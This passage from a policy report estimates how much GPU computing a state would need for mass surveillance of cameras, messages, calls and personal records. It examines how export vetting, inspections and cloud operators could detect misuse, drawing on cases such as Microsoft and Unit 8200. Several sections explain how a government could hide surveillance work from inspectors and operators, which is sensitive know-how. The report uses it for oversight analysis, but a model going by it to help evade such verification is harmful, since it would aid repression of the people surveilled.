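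A model ten times larger would need roughly ten times as many GPUs, so the state could not run it on every camera with one authorisation. It could instead buy video analysis as a service. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, found that analysing video with Google's Gemini appeared to cost about 10 cents an hour. At that price, covering all of Moscow's cameras would cost $520,000 a day, or $190 million a year, which a rich government could afford.

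### A country's messages and records

NVIDIA's video test also gives a rough estimate of how fast a GPU could process text. The model receives each ten seconds of video as 7,840 tokens, so a GPU handling 51 streams processes about 40,000 tokens a second, or 3.5 billion a day. Text might go faster because it needs no image processing, although handling many short messages separately would slow it somewhat.

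Suppose a country has 30 million people who each send 50 messages a day. Allow 100 tokens per message, including a share of the instructions to the model. The daily volume is 150 billion tokens:

150 billion ÷ 3.5 billion ≈ 43 GPUs, or 0.1 per cent of 35,000

If the state also wanted the model to read the transcripts of its million hours of calls, it would need about four more GPUs, since people speak roughly 9,000 words an hour. Getting readable messages is harder. Many apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, and more GPUs won't help the state read those.

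Record linking needs the least computing. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader says that building profiles of millions of people from billions of data points "used to be computationally impractical" and is now trivial. The video test supports his claim, because its description task, in which the model reads nearly 8,000 tokens and writes 100, is about the same size as summarising a personal file. One GPU did this task 3.3 times a second, or about 285,000 times a day. At that rate, four GPUs could summarise a million files a day and cover all 30 million people in a month.

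### Training

The computing needed for training varies greatly with the model. Suppose engineers train a face-recognition network on 40 million photographs, using each photograph 20 times at 75 billion operations per use. The total is 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the speed of an NVIDIA H100 as about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would finish in two days. Even if the software ran ten times slower, the job would take less than three weeks.

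A government might instead want its own large language model, trained from scratch on the national language and perhaps on police files. Training takes an estimated six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as the face-recognition network. The government would need about 2,030 H100s to finish in 90 days.

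These GPUs would also have to exchange data constantly, so they need fast connections and usually share a site. Processing calls, messages and camera feeds, by contrast, can be split into small independent jobs that can run anywhere.

### If the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten

The number of GPUs needed is proportional to the volume of work divided by the speed of each GPU, so a tenfold error in either estimate changes the result tenfold.

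| Task | GPUs needed | Share of 35,000 | If the estimate is ten times too high | If it is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising 1 million personal files a day | 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 35 |
| Reading 1.5 billion messages a day | 43 | 0.1% | 5 | 430 |
| Transcribing 1 million hours of calls a day | 100 | 0.3% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training a national language model in 90 days | 2,030 | 5.8% | 203 | 20,300 |
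| Detecting and tracking on 217,000 cameras, every frame | 4,340 | 12% | 434 | 43,400 |
| Describing video from 217,000 cameras | 6,580 | 19% | 658 | 65,800 |

Errors in the estimates for calls, messages and files hardly matter to a verifier. Transcribing the calls would take less than 3 per cent of the authorised chips even if it needed ten times the estimated computing. The error matters a great deal for cameras, because the state might need anywhere from about 1 per cent of the authorised chips to more than the authorised total.

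The rights group Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain warns in *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* that 18,000 GB300 chips would give the Saudi authorities more advanced ways to spy on citizens, such as face recognition. Saudi Arabia would not need the deal for face recognition. As the school in Xinjiang shows, gaming cards and cheap terminals are enough to recognise faces on a small scale, and on these estimates a few dozen GPUs could serve thousands of cameras. The 18,000 chips would make a bigger difference to analysis that would be hard to run without them, such as having a model describe the footage from every camera in a city.

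### Would the work stand out?

In a data centre with 35,000 GPUs, a verifier who measured only total computing would almost certainly miss the transcription of calls. If the operator achieves 50 per cent utilisation and the verifier assumes 35 per cent, the operator can hide the output of 10,500 GPUs. That is more than any central estimate in the table and a hundred times the number needed to transcribe the calls.

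A large authorisation makes small abuses harder to find, because they take up a smaller share of the site's capacity. In a data centre with 1,000 GPUs, the same transcription would use a tenth of the capacity, and the operator would have to account for it.

Observers outside the site have even less evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program missed four, all with capacities below 10 megawatts, including two of only 0.5 megawatts. If each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100 GPUs need 0.15 megawatts. Even the 6,580 GPUs needed to describe Moscow's video would draw just under 10 megawatts. Investigators can also search electricity records for a high load that stays flat day and night, but 0.15 megawatts is not high for a commercial building. A state that moved such work to a separate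 server room could expect satellites to miss it.

Training a national model would be easier to notice, because it ties up thousands of connected GPUs for weeks. City-wide video would be easier to spot in network traffic than in chip use. At four megabits a second per camera, 217,000 cameras send about 870 gigabits a second to the data centre around the clock. A million hours of calls a day, at ordinary telephone quality, average less than 3 gigabits a second. An inspector who found the video traffic would know that someone was analysing a city's cameras, but a transport department counting cars could produce the same traffic.

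## What can customer vetting and site inspections establish?

A hundred GPUs transcribing telephone calls in a large data centre are hard to detect from outside. A verifier can instead question the customer as part of vetting, or inspect the site. Together, these methods can usually establish where the chips are and who rents them, and give a fair picture of what the chips compute. They rarely establish what the computation is for, and they are weakest when the customer is a police force or ministry that has given its real name.

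### What BIS asks of an applicant

BIS's questions for data centre operators that want to become validated end users are a good guide to what an exporter could ask any customer. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* (2024) lists what applicants had to submit when the programme for data centres began in October 2024. BIS changed some of the questions in January 2025, and the new wording appears in BIS's *Part 748* as it stood in May 2026. The rescission of the Diffusion Rule that November very probably undid those changes and may have ended the programme.

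Vetting starts with the applicant giving every name it does business under, a street address (a post office box is not enough) and the address of each site where the chips will run. An exporter can compare these with company registers and BIS's restricted lists. The applicant then describes its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, although a determined buyer can hide its real owner behind other companies.

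Every applicant must also outline its business with government or military organisations. In 2024 BIS asked data centres about this again in a list of extra questions. In January 2025 it narrowed that second question to the governments and armed forces of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which made it mainly about China. An operator with a contract from its own interior ministry still had to mention the contract in the general overview.

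The applicant must also state what it will use the chips for. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a promise to keep to the authorised uses and admit American officials for on-site reviews. BIS can then punish a false statement about the use as a breach, even if the use itself would have been hard to prohibit.

BIS also wants a plan showing how much computing each end use requires. An exporter can check the plan with arithmetic. Suppose a police force says it will transcribe 10,000 hours of emergency calls a day. Cohere's model transcribes 418 hours of speech per GPU-hour on an older chip, so one GPU running all day could do the work. If the police order 500, the exporter should ask why they need the rest. But this check only detects orders that are larger than the declared use requires. A city might declare 60 GPUs for counting cars on 3,000 cameras, which is a reasonable number,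 and then use them to search for faces instead.

A logging and monitoring plan and a customer list also matter for later inspections. The plan helps determine whether an inspector will find any records. The list covers the data centre's current and potential customers, and is required unless the law forbids disclosure or the circumstances are exceptional. In January 2025 BIS limited this requirement to applicants seeking approval for a single country, so the big American cloud companies, which could apply for worldwide approval, would not have had to provide a list with their applications.

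Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, among others, then vote. Approval must be unanimous, so a State Department official who distrusts a country's police could block it. Removing an operator takes a majority, so that official could not reverse an approval alone, even though reports of abuse are likely to come after the chips have been delivered.

Under the October 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS also considers whether the host country's government has given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The rule's introduction cites mass surveillance as one of the dangers of advanced AI, but none of its examples of conditions that BIS might impose concerns how a tenant treats the people it monitors. The examples cover security, access by parties or countries of concern, inspections and limits on computing power.

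A careful exporter also looks for warning signs. For smuggling, these include a buyer that registered as a company last month, or a delivery address without enough electricity to run the chips ordered. Signs that a buyer may use the chips for repression include a published tender for software that sorts faces by ethnicity, a court ruling against the buyer's earlier surveillance, or the absence of a law on biometric data in its country. BIS's May 2025 guidance to the chip industry was about preventing diversion, so an exporter would have to list the signs of repression itself.

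The last step is to repeat the vetting, because uses can change after the sale. Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024), an approved operator had to report any material change promptly. Twice a year it also had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, an account of how it was using them, and a list of its customers with a description of what each one did. BIS could learn from these reports that a police force had become a customer, but it would be much less likely to learn that an existing police customer had switched from looking for stolen cars to looking for demonstrators, because the operator might not know.

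### When the customer is openly the state

An interior ministry that gives its real name can answer almost all of these questions truthfully.

| Question | What it may reveal about a disguised reseller | What an interior ministry can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who are you? | A false name or an empty office | Its real name and address |
| Who owns you? | A hidden foreign parent | The state |
| What are your government ties? | An undisclosed contract | It is the government |
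| What are the chips for? | A use that doesn't fit the business | "Public safety", which fits |
| How much computing do you need? | Far more chips than the work requires | A plausible number |
| Who else will use them? | Unexplained tenants | Its own police departments |

To learn more, an exporter would have to ask which law permits the surveillance, who approves each search, and whether anyone outside the police reviews the approvals. It would also need to know how many searches officers made last year, for what offences, and how many requests the reviewer refused. Another question is how long the police keep face data from passers-by who matched nothing. The answers would help in applying the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. BIS asked applicants none of these questions in Supplement No. 8.

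Such questions would work best where the state has no good answer, for example because no law covers the system. They would work less well against a government that passes a broad law and appoints its own reviewer. Even then, an exporter could use them to get a narrower promise. A promise not to run face searches on footage of demonstrations is easier to check than a promise not to use the chips for repression, because an inspector would know which footage and dates to ask about.

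### An inspection, step by step

BIS inspections, called end-use checks, include pre-licence checks before the goods leave and post-shipment verifications. An officer visits the buyer, confirms that it can account for the goods and is using them as intended, and collects evidence such as photographs and shipping papers. Establishing how a data centre uses its chips would take a longer, four-step inspection.

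**Counting the chips.** The inspector starts with the serial numbers in the shipping records, picks some at random and asks to see those chips. Checking all of them is unnecessary. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 350 of a site's 35,000 GPUs (1 per cent) are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip 95 per cent of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample and read some serial numbers directly off the hardware, because the operator controls what its management software displays. The check supports the claim that the chips are at the site, but it provides no evidence about who is using them, since tenants connect remotely.

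**Comparing tenants with declarations.** The inspector compares the operator's declared customer list with contracts, invoices, payments and active accounts. A paying tenant missing from the list is a clear breach, as is a declared tenant renting ten times what the operator reported. This step supports the claim about users only for the operator's direct customers, not for those customers' own customers.

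Randomly sampling a site's logs also makes small workloads easier to find, such as a hundred GPUs transcribing calls around the clock at a 35,000-GPU site. If the inspector draws about 1,050 GPU-hours at random from the year's logs, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one comes from the transcription. This works only if the logs are complete and describe each job accurately, so the inspector should compare them with independent records, such as the electricity company's bills.

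The logs support the claim about what computation was run. An entry for speech recognition could belong to a call centre or a secret police force, and the tenant's name may show which. If the tenant is the ordinary police, the inspector needs other records, showing whose calls officers transcribed, under which warrant and in which investigation. Governments have a legitimate reason to withhold these from foreign officials, since they contain the private data of suspects, victims and witnesses. An independent domestic court or data protection authority could read them with less harm.

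**Interviewing staff.** Interviews are the only one of the four steps that might yield direct evidence of the system's purpose. An engineer may know which office sends the watchlist, how often it changes, and who receives an alert when a face matches. Asking about these details is more useful than asking whether the system is used for repression, because the inspector can compare the answers with the logs and with what other employees say separately. A frank admission would be strong evidence. Reassuring answers would be weak evidence, even from several employees, because many engineers will know only that a file of faces arrives each morning, and those who know more may be afraid to speak, particularly if a government official is in the room.

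BIS's rules on reviewing validated end users did not mention interviews, or any records that a tenant keeps for itself.

### How many inspectors are there?

BIS's export control officers, stationed at embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. There were 12 of them in June 2025, when the head of BIS asked Congress for money to increase the number to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later there were 25, and BIS wanted more than 65, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* shows the large gaps left by the earlier staffing, with officers in nine locations and one person covering all of South-East Asia and Australia. Prosecutors have since charged three people with routing $2.5 billion worth of American servers to China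 through companies in South-East Asia.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, when BIS can still refuse the sale, compared with about 30,500 licence applications processed in calendar year 2025. Export control officers did roughly 1,620 of the checks, or about 88 per cent. If there were 12 officers for most of that year, each made about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. An officer working at that pace can confirm that a machine is in the right room, but drawing a thousand entries from a data centre's logs and interviewing its engineers would take much longer.

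The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how well the checks work by reviewing 676 of them from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that concerned the risk of goods reaching Russia or Belarus. BIS had rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying fully with its licence terms and American export rules. An interior ministry that used its GPUs to identify demonstrators could therefore earn a favourable rating if no licence term prohibited that use.

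The record-keeping was poor. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined in detail, 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Staff could produce documents for most of these when asked, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing photographs or other evidence from the site. Such gaps would be a serious problem in a case about repression, where an investigator may need to compare visits several years apart.

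### When the host refuses or delays

BIS rates a check "unverified" when the officer can't complete it, such as when the buyer won't cooperate or the officer can't get into the building. About 14 per cent of the Russia and Belarus checks were rated unverified. After any unverified check, staff must add the buyer to an internal watch list so that its future licence applications get a closer look. They may also nominate it for the Unverified List, a public register that restricts its trade.

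BIS set deadlines for governments in October 2022. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the buyer on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a visit, it starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List, which is a much heavier penalty.

BIS has often been slow to act on failed visits. In the 94 unverified cases, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 15 buyers that staff had never put on the watch list and 19 that they added only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. Eight of the 94 cases led to a listing on the Unverified List. In another, the officer recommended listing a company that had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be, but BIS did not list it. BIS attributed the lapses to staff turnover and a heavy workload after the new sanctions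 on Russia.

Delaying an inspection makes it easier for a state to hide misuse of GPUs than to hide that GPUs are missing. It would struggle to replace thousands of missing GPUs in 60 days, but it could delete a watchlist in a minute or move the face searches to another building for a week. The penalties also suit companies better than governments. Closer scrutiny of licence applications would not threaten an Emirati agency that no longer needs a licence. Adding a friendly country's interior ministry to the Entity List would be a serious diplomatic step, and officials would have to decide on it with only a cancelled visit as evidence.

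### The Urumqi computing centre

In 2020, Mozur and Clark described a police-linked computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Intel and Nvidia chips had powered it since it opened in 2016. By 2019, newer American chips had helped it onto the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Intel and Nvidia both said they had been unaware of any misuse.

Sugon, the Chinese company that supplied the centre's computers, told the reporters that the centre had been meant for tracking number plates and other city management, and had moved to other uses when the systems worked badly. Many exporters would have accepted this explanation, but Chinese official media were still describing the centre in 2020 as a place for processing video and images.

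Ordinary vetting in 2016 would have found a real company, a real site and a plausible municipal purpose. BIS did not add Sugon to the Entity List until June 2019, and it did so because of the company's military work. An inspector who counted the chips would have found them where they were supposed to be. Better questions could still have helped. The buyer's links to the authorities were publicly known, and by 2019, when reports of mass detention in Xinjiang were widespread, processing video for a government there was a warning sign. A second round of vetting before the newer chips arrived would have had much more evidence to consider.

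### Microsoft's audit of AnyVision

An audit can establish more when it tests a specific allegation. In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund invested in AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company. AnyVision agreed to follow Microsoft's published principles for face recognition, which opposed using it for surveillance that infringes democratic freedoms. That October, NBC News reported that AnyVision's software was powering a secret military project to watch Palestinians in the West Bank.

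Microsoft hired a team at the law firm Covington & Burling, led by former US attorney general Eric Holder. The team reviewed evidence of how customers were using AnyVision's products and compared it with the pledge. Microsoft and AnyVision published the conclusion in March 2020. The lawyers found that the software was used at border crossings between Israel and the West Bank but did not power the mass surveillance programme described in the press, so they could not substantiate a breach.

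That result is more useful than a favourable rating because it confirmed one government use and rejected a specific claim about another. But it was limited to what an audit of a supplier could find. An army decides what its software supplier may know, so a supplier can keep honest records that are still incomplete.

Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition. It explained that a minority stake generally doesn't give it the oversight and control it has over its own technology. But its oversight of its own technology was also limited, and in 2025 it had to review how Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using its cloud. A chip exporter usually has less access than Microsoft had in either case, because it has neither an investor's access to the company's management nor a cloud provider's access to the system.

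### NSO Group's government customers

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, sells only to governments, so its vetting had to assess states themselves. In a June 2021 transparency report, the company said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and examined each buyer's human rights record before a sale. It said it had turned down about 15 per cent of potential new Pegasus business over the previous year for human rights reasons. Its contracts limited Pegasus to use against serious crime and terrorism. NSO said it could not see whom its customers targeted, but could demand their logs after a complaint.

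The following month a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. Amnesty International's security laboratory had examined 67 phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO disputed the reporting. In November 2021 BIS put the company on the Entity List, saying NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target journalists, activists and others.

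Court papers released in 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO revealed that the company had disconnected ten government customers for abuse. NSO therefore acted on some of what it learned after a sale, but its checks before the sale had passed all ten customers.

The outside evidence came mainly from the victims' phones. Pegasus leaves traces on the device it attacks, and a laboratory can find them without help from the government or the supplier. Face searches and call transcription leave no such traces on the target's phone. A verifier of exported GPUs would therefore lack the kind of evidence that did most to expose NSO's customers.

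### Do inspections deter misuse?

Supporters of inspections can point to the records that inspections create. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former senior BIS agent named Dunlap said that investigators reconstruct cases from paperwork and end-use checks. A signed declaration, a chip inventory and a list of tenants could later show whose chips were in the building and what the buyer had promised, for example if, three years after the inspection, a lawyer produces an arrest report that mentions a face match.

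The deterrent effect is harder to demonstrate. BIS checks less than 1 per cent of exported items each year, and the auditors concluded that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. A large data centre is a more obvious target than most shipments, so it should be more likely to be visited. But punishment is slow. During the two years the auditors reviewed, BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven of them, and cases generally take four to five years. The risk of punishment may still deter a company that depends on American chips, but perhaps not a government that fears for its survival.

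Critics reply that an inspector on an announced visit sees only what the host wants to show. Before a check, BIS staff do notify the foreign government, the company or both, and officers arrange the visit with the embassy and the host, which may itself be the party suspected of repression.

Advance notice of an inspection weakens checks on software and staff the most. With a few days' warning, a ministry can stop the searches, load a harmless watchlist and tell its engineers what to say. Notice is less of a problem for checks on hardware, and even less for checks on records that have already left the country. If an operator has sent BIS a customer list and an account of its computing every six months, it can't rewrite those reports once an inspection is announced. It would have to produce logs, invoices and electricity bills that agree with several years of them. Inspectors can make faking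 these documents harder by choosing which dates and serial numbers to check before they arrive and keeping the choice secret until then.

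## What can a cloud operator see of its customers' work?

A cloud operator deals with its customers every day, whereas an inspector might visit a data centre once in several years. The operator knows which account is paying, how much computing and storage the account uses, and when. Whether it can also read a customer's files depends on the type of service and on who holds the encryption keys. On most services, the operator could read far more than it does but promises customers that it won't.

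In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's cloud service over mass surveillance, relying on its own business records without opening the customer's files. But the surveillance had reportedly been running on Microsoft's servers since 2022, and the company acted only after journalists reported on it.

### The same job on five kinds of service

Suppose an interior ministry wants to transcribe a million hours of recorded telephone calls a day and search the text for names. For each kind of service, the table shows what the operator would learn if the ministry used it for the relevant part of the job.

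| Service | What the bill shows | What else the operator can observe | Can the operator read the calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | 13 servers with eight GPUs each | Power draw, temperature, hardware faults | Not without tampering, if the ministry encrypts the disks |
| Virtual machines | The same GPUs, by the hour | When machines start and stop, how heavily they use processors and disks | Yes, by copying memory or disks |
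| Managed storage and databases | About 29 terabytes more each day | Number and size of files, and which accounts open them | Yes, unless the ministry encrypts them first |
| Transcription service | A million hours of speech a day | The language, the features used, errors | Yes, while the service processes them |
| Hosted language model | About 12 billion tokens a day | The model used, warnings from abuse filters | Yes, as transcripts, along with the ministry's instructions |

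A ministry that rents bare machines gets whole servers and installs all the software itself. The operator supplies electricity, cooling and a network connection, so it can tell that a server is busy but not what program is running. If the ministry rents virtual machines instead, the operator runs a hypervisor, a program that divides each physical server into several simulated ones. The hypervisor controls their memory and disks, so the operator could copy these and look for recordings.

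In managed storage, the operator manages the files as well as the disks. The large clouds encrypt stored files by default, but usually with keys they manage themselves, so the encryption protects the files from someone who steals a disk but not from the operator. File names can also reveal a lot, for example if the ministry names each recording after the caller's telephone number, though an operator may treat the names as private too.

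Operators can see more when they provide transcription or hosted models, because they run the AI themselves. Operators typically charge for transcription by the length of the audio, so the bill alone shows that the ministry is processing speech, and how much. With a hosted language model, the ministry's instructions may state the purpose, such as finding every caller who mentions a demonstration. Many operators run automatic filters on these requests to catch prohibited uses, and some let staff review what the filters flag. Operators sometimes exempt approved customers from that review.

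Under every service, the operator sees much the same information about network traffic: how much data moves, when, and between which addresses. Encryption normally hides the content. Even so, a steady 3 gigabits a second flowing from the national telephone company to a ministry's account would be a strong hint of surveillance.

Operators log account actions, such as creating a machine or opening a new service. But customers often have to switch on the more detailed logs, which show who opened which file, and they usually control those logs afterwards.

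Support requests can be more informative than any log, because the customer explains its problem in words. If a ministry asks why transcription fails on noisy telephone lines, the operator learns roughly what the ministry is doing. But a security agency may insist on support engineers with its own security clearance, who may not feel free to tell their managers what they learn.

A ministry with good engineers can choose how much to reveal to the cloud operator. It can download an open speech model, run it on bare-metal servers and never ask the operator for help. Buying through a software company would also keep the ministry's name off the account.

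### What encryption hides

If a cloud operator holds the key to a customer's file, it can break a promise not to read the file, or a court can order it to open the file. Without the key, it can't read the file even if ordered to. Cloud companies sell several arrangements in which customers control their own keys, but these differ in whether the operator also has access to the keys.

In the most common arrangement, the customer creates an encryption key and keeps it in the operator's key-storage service. The customer can make the files unreadable by withdrawing the key. Until then, the operator's systems use the key whenever they open a file, so the customer still depends largely on the operator's rules. In a stricter version, the customer keeps the key on its own equipment outside the cloud. The operator's systems must then send a request to that equipment to unlock data, and the customer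 can refuse. If the customer agrees, a readable copy stays in the memory of the operator's computers until the work ends.

In the strictest method, the customer encrypts the files before uploading them and never shares the key, so the operator can't read what it stores. But the operator's transcription service can't read the recordings either, so the ministry has to decrypt them somewhere else before processing them.

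Confidential computing largely removes this drawback. The processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted or isolated while it runs, so the hypervisor can no longer read it, and recent data centre GPUs extend this protection to AI work. Before handing over its key, the ministry can check a signed statement from the hardware (an attestation) about the software running on it. Researchers have broken several of these systems using equipment attached to the server. An operator could in principle use the same methods, but it would then be attacking its own customer.

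With all this protection, the operator would still see the ministry's name on the account, 13 busy servers and 29 terabytes of data arriving every day, but it could no longer tell that the data was speech.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is roughly the Israeli army's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation +972 Magazine published in August 2025 with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within the Azure cloud. At the time, the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects, but it wanted to keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources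 gave the goal as "a million calls an hour".

The Associated Press gave the first public warning in February 2025, six months before that investigation. It reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, which it transcribed and translated. Internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, as the agency recalled in a later report published by SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

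Microsoft reviewed the matter and hired an outside firm to find more facts. In May 2025, after dozens of employees were interviewed and documents were reviewed, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Fortune noted that the company did not name the outside firm or release its report.

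Microsoft acknowledged that the review had gaps, because the company could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres. Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 its servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. +972 Magazine could not establish how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

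The investigation drew on those documents and on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army needed to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse. Human Rights Watch (2025) cited the reported use of the material for blackmail and detention when it joined other groups in pressing Microsoft to act. Several sources defended the system, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

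Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. The Israeli army said it acted in accordance with international law. In a second statement, the army denied that Microsoft was working or had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days after publication, Microsoft asked Covington & Burling, the law firm that had audited AnyVision, to conduct a new review with help from technical consultants. By then the unit may already have moved the recordings. It took the collection, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to the Guardian's account in JTA. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. CBS News reported that neither Amazon nor the army answered the newspaper's questions about this.

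On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not access the customer's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. The evidence of Azure storage use is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing data.

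Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. When the Associated Press (AP) asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other subscriptions, the company declined to answer. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision had done "no damage" to the army's capabilities. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli media quoted military officials as saying the unit had expected Microsoft's decision and backed up its data.

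The law firm finished its work without changing its findings. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes the steps that followed. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, reviewing how it oversees staff who hold foreign security clearances, and letting employees report concerns anonymously. It also plans to review its policies periodically as circumstances change. None of the published steps commits Microsoft to monitoring customers' usage for signs of surveillance.

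On December 7, 2026, the day before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal groups called on the company to keep its promise to publish the full factual findings, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). Regulators may obtain more evidence, because they can demand records that Microsoft has no obligation to show the public. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft because its European headquarters is there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

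### Why did journalists find it first?

Microsoft said it had "no information" about the kind of data Unit 8200 was storing, according to JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government*. If that is true, the company knew how much storage the ministry was using but not what data it held.

Anyone who knew that the files were recorded calls could have inferred from the amount of data that the unit was very unlikely to be recording only suspects. At the conversion rate used in the August investigation, 8,000 terabytes hold about 139 million hours of audio. That is about 25 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. If the calls had come from only 50,000 suspects, each would have accounted for about 2,800 hours, or nearly four months of talking without a break.

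Without that knowledge, thousands of terabytes could be drone video or backups. Heavy use of Arabic transcription or translation from the same subscriptions would have narrowed the possibilities. The September review relied on a similar combination of storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services. Microsoft has not published the figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

Much of this evidence probably existed in May, since the unit had reportedly been using the storage for about three years. The Associated Press had already made the general allegation, but the August reports were more detailed. They named a unit, a country and a type of file, and Microsoft said it was responding to "additional and precise allegations". Investigators can learn much more from the same bills when they know which subscriptions to examine and what those might contain.

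Some employees may have known more than the records showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 had explained to executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was running out of space for audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Some of the engineers on the project were reportedly veterans of the unit. Microsoft denies that its leadership knew of the surveillance, but it has decided to re-examine foreign security clearances, which suggests that it sees a risk of staff keeping a customer's secrets from it. Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to ask, because the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents from 2023.

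Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, and said that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft's records could confirm who the customer was and what services it was using, while people inside the intelligence service explained what the recordings were for. A verifier can't count on having such sources. Israel has journalists who investigate its army and officers who will talk to them. In a state that imprisons both, a cloud operator might take much longer to learn what the same storage was being used for.

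Internal records can reveal what a customer's work is for when they show software whose purpose is known. Palestinians use an Israeli military app called Al Munasseq to request permits to work, pray, visit family or get medical care. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft for hosting parts of the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app*. They relied on a whistleblower's technical logs, which Amnesty International's security laboratory had reviewed. The groups say the logs show that servers in the Netherlands run the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions. According to the complaint, these functions include making permit holders confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie and their location, using a module that probably performs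 face recognition. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies fully with national privacy rules.

Microsoft told Anadolu that it would answer any questions from regulators, and that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". If so, it still depends on others to notice a problem, as it did in 2025.

### Project Nimbus: a contract that limits enforcement

Microsoft could disable the subscriptions because its terms of service allowed it to. Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly bars those companies from doing the same. They won the $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, in 2021, and provide cloud services and machine learning tools from within Israel. The digital rights group EFF notes that little is known about the details, but the Israeli Finance Ministry said at the time that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment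 and others".

In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked documents about the deal. The deal bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their clouds, according to the excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also bars them from suspending or withdrawing access, even if they find that a customer has broken their terms of service. The ban applies even if the companies change their policies, according to the version republished by The Wire.

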